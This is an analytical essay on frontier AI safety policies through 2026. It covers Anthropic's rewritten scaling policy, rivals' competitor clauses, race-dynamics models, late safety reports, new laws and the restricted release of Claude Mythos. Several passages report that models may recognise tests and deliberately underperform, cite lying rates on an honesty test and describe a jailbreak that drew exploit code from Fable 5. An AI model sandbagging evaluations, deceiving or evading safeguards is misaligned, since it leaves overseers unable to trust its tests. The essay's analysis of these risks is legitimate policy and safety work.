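Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one list of what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of its rivals. Several harder measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

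The company also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system. Such goals can speed up useful work, but Anthropic does not have to hold back a model if it misses one.

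Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months on its released models and some of its internal ones. In each report, the company has to explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If its argument depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, must both approve the report. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on the chance that Anthropic's models act against the company's intentions.

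Anthropic must get external review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. It has gone further than required. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

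The policy still mentions delay in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match their protection, and delay if necessary. It will also try to copy any rival's clearly better safeguard that it can adopt at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

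These commitments leave a large gap. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a rival is close behind and cannot show that its own models are safe. Anthropic also gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

### Later versions and the November threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, it gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, committed the company to disclosing when it redacts a public report. It also narrowed the required distribution of the complete version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

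Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly the main reason that progress has doubled in speed. In Anthropic's example of doubling, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, the year's gain would be about 81-fold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not reached the threshold. Meeting the threshold means the promises in the appendix may start to matter soon, but they still require clear evidence about rivals. Anthropic said it was "evaluating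 the implications".

### Competitor clauses at four developers

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found such clauses or something close to them at six companies. The table shows the terms at four of the six, as of October 2025 or earlier.

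| Developer | Date | When safeguards can be weaker | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press for US regulation |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | None; Google removed this wording in September 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | None |
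| Meta | February 2025 | The harm could happen without Meta's model, so the model does not count as "critical" | None |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts rigorously; add no meaningful risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of this |

Meta's exception is the least obvious. Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the company's critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Once a rival's model offers the same dangerous help, Meta's promise may no longer apply.

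The four companies earn their money in different ways, yet all adopted such terms within about six months. Amazon and Microsoft, the other two in the GovAI brief, published looser versions in February 2025. Companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris that month, which explains the February timing but not why they made their safeguards depend on other companies' models. Shared competitive pressure could explain that choice, and so could copying, since Anthropic had published its wider exception four months earlier.

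### What most frameworks now contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is a comparison of twelve frameworks, as they stood in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
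| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies describe how they will change their own rules, but four do not say when they would stop developing a model. METR counted whether each element was present, so its count is a poor measure of how strong the elements are. For example, METR credits Meta with conditions for halting both release and development, despite Meta's definition of "critical". METR also used the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pause commitment.

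The frameworks come from companies that sell advertising, cloud computing, chips and business software. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, which would explain why such different businesses produced such similar documents. Anthropic has now weakened its promises, which gives other companies a precedent for weakening theirs.

### Measuring risk against a rival

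Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists, so it depends heavily on the baseline. A model that can guide someone through making a weapon adds a lot of risk compared with an internet search, but it may seem to add almost none if a rival already sells a model that gives the same help. Williams and colleagues point out that this reasoning would sound odd in other industries, since a regulator would hardly let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

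To use a competitor clause properly, a developer must establish that the rival's model is equally capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add meaningful risk. Developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities, and rivals keep some of their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to overrate the rival's model and underrate its safeguards.

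Even with perfect information, total risk can rise. A terrorist may not know which model is most permissive, may find it hard to switch, or may combine two models with different strengths. Accidents such as bad medical advice become more common as more people use poorly protected models. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If two developers each run a model with a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

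Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these clauses can lower standards across an industry. One careless developer can cause a sudden fall, as rivals relax their safeguards to keep up. Standards can also slip gradually, because each company adds an amount of risk that looks negligible by itself. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious incident is 2 per cent, and each of five developers considers it negligible to raise the current chance by a twentieth. If each does so once, the chance rises to about 2.6 per cent. After three rounds it is about 4.2 per cent, more than double the original figure, although every developer followed its own rule.

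OpenAI's clause offers some protection against this, because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. If it judges that rival correctly, its safeguards should not fall below those of the weakest developer. But they could still fall a long way if that developer has hardly any.

### Two developers deciding whether to wait

A simple game shows how much a developer's decision to release a model depends on the rewards for going first. Two developers each have a new model without adequate safeguards, and each can wait or release it. The payoffs are invented numbers that combine profit with everything the developer wants to avoid, including lawsuits, a damaged reputation and harm to the public.

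| Outcome | Large reward for releasing alone | Small reward for releasing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 each | 3 each |
| One releases, the other waits | 4 for the one that releases, 0 for the other | 2 for the one that releases, 0 for the other |
| Both release | 1 each | 1 each |

When the reward is large, a developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Releasing gives it 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Good intentions change this outcome only if they are strong enough to change the payoffs.

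When the reward is small, a developer prefers to wait as long as its rival waits. It will release only if it doesn't trust the rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival waits and *g* is the payoff from releasing alone, waiting is better when

3*p* > *gp* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/(4 − *g*)

With *g* = 2, the developer must be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will wait. With *g* = 2.5, it must be more than two-thirds sure, and with *g* at 3 or more, even certainty is not enough. It is also harder to be confident that every rival will wait when there are more of them. If each of five rivals is 90 per cent likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that all of them wait is only 59 per cent.

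An unconditional promise to pause works well when the reward is small, because the rival can safely wait too. When the reward is large, the rival releases anyway and the developer that kept its promise gets nothing. Anthropic made essentially this argument against its old policy.

With a competitor clause, a developer waits at first but releases if its rival does. This limits the developer's losses and can also discourage the rival from releasing. Suppose the reward is large and the rival, after releasing first, has the market to itself for a fraction *t* of the period. The rival earns 4 during that time and 1 afterwards, or 1 + 3*t* on average, which is less than the 3 it gets from waiting if *t* is below two-thirds. A clause can therefore support caution if developers can see what their rivals are doing and respond quickly. But if one developer wrongly believes that the other has released,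 it releases too, the other follows under its own clause, and both drop from 3 to 1.

The default also matters. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would keep its safeguards high unless a rival failed to match them. As Williams and Freund point out, it now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Two developers following the older rule will both wait, because neither gives the other a reason to release. Under the newer rule, each may go ahead while it looks for evidence that the other is being careful. The protections Anthropic maintains regardless of its rivals soften this effect, but they do not include a pause.

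Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a similar contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing.

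Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake, the second team has to reduce its safety to just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. This is worthwhile if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is therefore *d*/*e*. If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and there is an even chance of disaster. If the lead is 0.5 instead, the leader can take every precaution.

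This finding supports Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead, but suggests that the promise will do little in a close race. Armstrong et al. also found that the danger tends to grow when there are more teams, when losing matters more to them, and when they know more about one another's capabilities. The last finding is a problem for competitor clauses, because a developer has to study its rivals' models closely to use one.

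### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, while laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could put some of the safeguards needed at higher levels in place alone. The research organisation RAND thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the strictest level on RAND's security scale.

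These reasons explain why Anthropic might have failed to meet its own requirements, but not why it could not then pause, since a company can always stop. To justify not pausing, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while competitors raced ahead.

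One argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that it had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that loses less by admitting to a danger may be more honest about it, but the public would then be hearing about risks that the company no longer promises to avoid.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rules. He still considers it a broken promise, because people had relied on the commitment, and he expects it to make agreements between developers and with governments harder. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who would see it as a failure of voluntary self-governance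 if Anthropic did not follow its own recommendations for the industry. The LessWrong commenter aysja argues that it is also a sign of failure if Anthropic cannot trust its own measurements of the capabilities that would trigger a pause.

Anthropic's promise to pause had such a narrow exception in 2023 that people who relied on it in its first year had good reason to think it firm. The usual reply, that the promise was always conditional, better fits the policy after October 2024. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding and did not correct them.

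Their stronger defence of Anthropic is that the alternatives were worse. If the company had kept the promise, it would eventually have had to pause or use the exception. They thought a pause unlikely, and using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding. They therefore prefer an open change of policy, especially as Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. This argument is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to pause, but accepting it means accepting the critics' main point, that the old promise was worth less than it appeared.

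### Money, rivals, thresholds or regulation

Anthropic had a strong financial reason to avoid a pause. Its revenue rose by almost $7 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. New models were only one cause of that growth, so a pause would probably have cost less, but Anthropic had also committed to large payments for chips and data centres. The safeguards it kept, such as misuse classifiers, are comparatively cheap.

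This fits the sceptics' prediction that cheap precautions survive and expensive ones weaken. However, a company that cared only about safety could have made the same choice if it accepted Anthropic's argument about rivals. Purely commercial motives also don't easily explain why Anthropic later voluntarily postponed training its next model, in November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that this followed other delays that Amodei called costly.

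The difficulty of measuring thresholds explains the form of Anthropic's new policy better than it explains why the company dropped its promise to pause. When Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it could have kept that rule. The new policy did not remove the difficulty either. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

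Weak regulation left the decision to Anthropic, because the laws that require developers to publish a framework do not require them to promise to pause. Binding rules for every developer would have answered most of Anthropic's argument about rivals. Williams and Freund think a company that believes this should campaign harder for such rules than Anthropic has.

Competition is the best explanation overall. It is the reason Anthropic emphasises, and it explains why companies as different as Meta and OpenAI adopted similar terms. Competition is partly about revenue, because a developer that falls behind loses customers as well as influence over safety. But rivals' clauses cannot have started the change at Anthropic, because it widened its own exception before Google, Meta or OpenAI had published theirs.

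The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military uses of Claude on 24 February, the day of the rewrite. The ultimatum cannot have prompted the rewrite, because Anthropic had already set at least one of its new roadmap goals by 19 February, but the dispute behind the ultimatum was older.

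Another coincidence is harder to dismiss. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid a rule that was about to apply, or it may have dropped a test that no longer gave clear results. Crossing the lower threshold would have required it to publish a detailed case that its models were safe. It had already begun writing similar reports voluntarily, which makes the first explanation less convincing, though the dates are consistent with both.

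## Safety reports published after launch

After Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it kept publishing a detailed safety report with each new model. Such a report, also called a model card or system card, costs much less than a pause because a company can write it while preparing the launch. Even so, Google, OpenAI and xAI all released important models in 2025 and published the safety reports late or not at all.

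### What a report contains and who promised one

A full report explains how the developer trained the model, how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, which safeguards the developer added and whether outsiders took part in the testing. It also gives the developer's judgment on whether the model has reached any threshold in the company's safety framework.

Reaching that verdict can take a lot of judgement. For its November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of biologists a research task and 16 hours to complete it with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's work has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided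 that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it.

Developers promised to publish such reports before laws required them. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading developers pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the best models at the time, according to Fortune (2025). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a larger group that included xAI promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and to explain what role outsiders played in assessing the risks. Neither pledge set a deadline for publication.

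### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model, but published no safety report. About three weeks later it published a six-page model card, which one governance expert called "meager". On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with details of particular tests. TIME reports that Google had found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The public had been using the model for a month before it could read those results. A longer technical report followed in June, when Google declared the model finished.

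In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. As Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they objected to the delay, the lack of detail about outside testing, and Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish reports on a fixed timetable, name its outside testers, and give the dates of their tests.

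Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the institute and other outsiders had tested the model. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a release. Google had called the March version a preview and promised a fuller report once the model was finished. Critics answer that a model carries the same risks whatever the company calls it. Google has a reasonable case on the wording, since neither pledge set a date, but a report that arrives a month late does little for people already using the model. Google's position on outside testing is weaker, because the Seoul commitments specifically included explaining who was involved. Some safety researchers think the launch date is the wrong deadline, since a company's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before the public does.

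Like Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed less that spring. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. Google and Meta had large profits from advertising, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the reduced disclosure. Pressure to match rivals' launches is a better one, although outsiders would see much the same pattern if the companies habitually treated reports as paperwork to finish later.

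### Three disputes over the companies' own rules

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, which staff at rival developers rarely do. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a model card until 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

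xAI also published its first full safety framework that month. It promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when someone gives them a reason to. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, thinks that honesty matters more in such a model, because coding agents act with less supervision. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent.

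OpenAI published a safety report on time for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, but the report led to a dispute over whether the company had followed its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The model was the first that OpenAI classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said the framework required any model with that classification to have safeguards against acting on aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged deep in the report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi both concluded that the wording was clear.

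Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its reading makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to measure. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and applied the stricter protections.

Google's dispute that month concerned Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on difficult problems. On 12 February, Google released an update that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher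 suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Whether or not that is true, such a large jump in performance seems to call for published results.

### Less time for testing

Testing can cost more than writing the report if it delays the release of a finished model. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a reasoning model, before its planned launch. Testers had about six months to examine GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with competitors.

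OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten routine tests, but it helps less with finding an unexpected weakness, understanding it and checking whether a repair works. The sources were anonymous and the tests differed between models, so the comparison with GPT-4 gives only a rough idea of what was lost.

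OpenAI kept publishing safety reports with its major launches, but the reports' lead writer, David Robinson, resigned in October 2026. In an essay that Zvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture.

### The laws that followed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity" in the industry. It recommended "trust but verify", in which companies publish more, outsiders check their claims, and the law protects whistleblowers. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill than the one he had vetoed. It requires developers to publish a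 safety report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

| Law | Developers covered | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
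| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk; no revenue threshold | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days under California's law and within 72 hours under New York's. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which Meta refused to do. Signatories must send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, even if they don't make them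 public.

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. If holding back a model for three weeks to finish a proper report cost it only 1 per cent of its sales over that time, it would lose about $39 million. A company that cared only about the fine would launch on time and pay it. The European maximum is much larger. It would be about $138 million based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, and about $1 billion based on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone.

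Fining developers for breaking rules they write themselves is also a problem because those rules can be weak or vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. It is also legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

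A vague framework therefore carries less legal risk for the company. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher complains that the compliance framework sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In a reply reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, and says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. The policy writer Dean Ball considers the law's openness a strength, since the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose the right technical standards. He may be right about legislators, but independent auditors or a standards body could set minimum requirements without fixing them in law.

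### Whether reports have become more punctual

Comparing launch and report dates before and after January 2026 gives a rough test of SB 53.

| Model | Released | First safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
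| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026, or a week earlier if Deep Think used it | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Mid-November 2026 | Within days |

Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. The safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra was already out when Zvi wrote *AI #195*, in the week the model appeared. The table includes only models for which both dates are reasonably clear, so it leaves out the autumn 2026 models from Google, Meta and xAI.

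Reports seem to have become more punctual, but SB 53 is only one possible cause. Google had a report ready for Gemini 3 Pro six weeks before the law took effect. By then Newsom had signed it, the European rules already applied, and the parliamentarians had publicly embarrassed the company. Anthropic published on time before any law required it to. The law probably matters most for developers that were previously late, and xAI would be the best test.

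The Future of Life Institute gave eight of the nine companies in its summer 2026 index a better grade for sharing information than for assessing risk. The exception was Meta, which received a D+ for both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment and between a B- and a B+ for information sharing. The two categories measure different things, but the grades suggest that even the more open companies are sharing a good deal of weak evidence.

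### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is much more detailed than most safety reports. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from the models acting against the company's intentions is low. METR examined the argument for this conclusion in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

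The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but their reasons were less reassuring than the company's. A developer can argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would not try. Jurkovic and colleagues mainly accepted the first argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The argument that a model is too weak becomes less convincing as models become more capable, and Anthropic released a more capable model less than three weeks after the review appeared.

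Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. They could then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem, even if Anthropic published the results promptly.

METR has also questioned Anthropic's evidence on how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to internal data for the August report. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic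 risk was low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Four days after that review, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 with a safety report estimating that AI progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, just under the threshold of a doubling. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.62 to 2.28, and the estimate was at least 2 in 32 of the 100 times that Anthropic refitted its statistical model. Zvi objects that these figures could not rule out a doubling even before Anthropic told investors, the next day, that it had met the threshold.

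## Restricted release of the strongest models: Claude Mythos and its successors

In April 2026, Anthropic went beyond safety reports and took the much more expensive step of restricting a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations it had chosen. In June it released a more heavily protected model of the same class to the public, but withdrew it three days later because of a government order.

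### Project Glasswing

Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the same skill to break into systems, and Anthropic expected other developers' models to acquire it soon.

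Project Glasswing gave defenders access first. It had 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

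Anthropic planned to build new safeguards, test them on a weaker model and eventually offer models this capable to all its customers.

On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). Anthropic warned that within 6 to 12 months many other developers might have models as capable as Mythos and might release them without similar safeguards. It had confidentially filed for its stock market listing on 1 June, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*.

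### The public version and its suspension

Anthropic launched two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead if misuse classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or if a customer seemed to be using Fable's answers to train a competing model (distillation). Anthropic made the classifiers strict so that it could release the model sooner, and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

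Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of dangerous answers, and did not find one. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law, which normally covers transfers of sensitive technology. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

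Most of what is known about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

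This argument about marginal risk is fairly convincing here, because Anthropic compared the models on the specific tasks in Amazon's report. But it shows only that this jailbreak was minor, and the government may have worried that someone would find a worse one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that universal jailbreaks would probably appear eventually. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness, no developer could release anything new.

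The suspension ended after Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and compute for testing. Tom's Hardware credits the new classifier with ending the suspension, though these promises may also have helped.

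The new classifier made Fable 5 refer more harmless coding and debugging requests to the weaker model. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, which could seriously damage the company's reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### OpenAI's vetted users and the limits on Sol

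OpenAI started a vetting programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI added more levels of identity checks in April. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI offered some members of the programme GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI did not copy the idea of vetting from Glasswing, although Anthropic's announcement may have affected when OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber.

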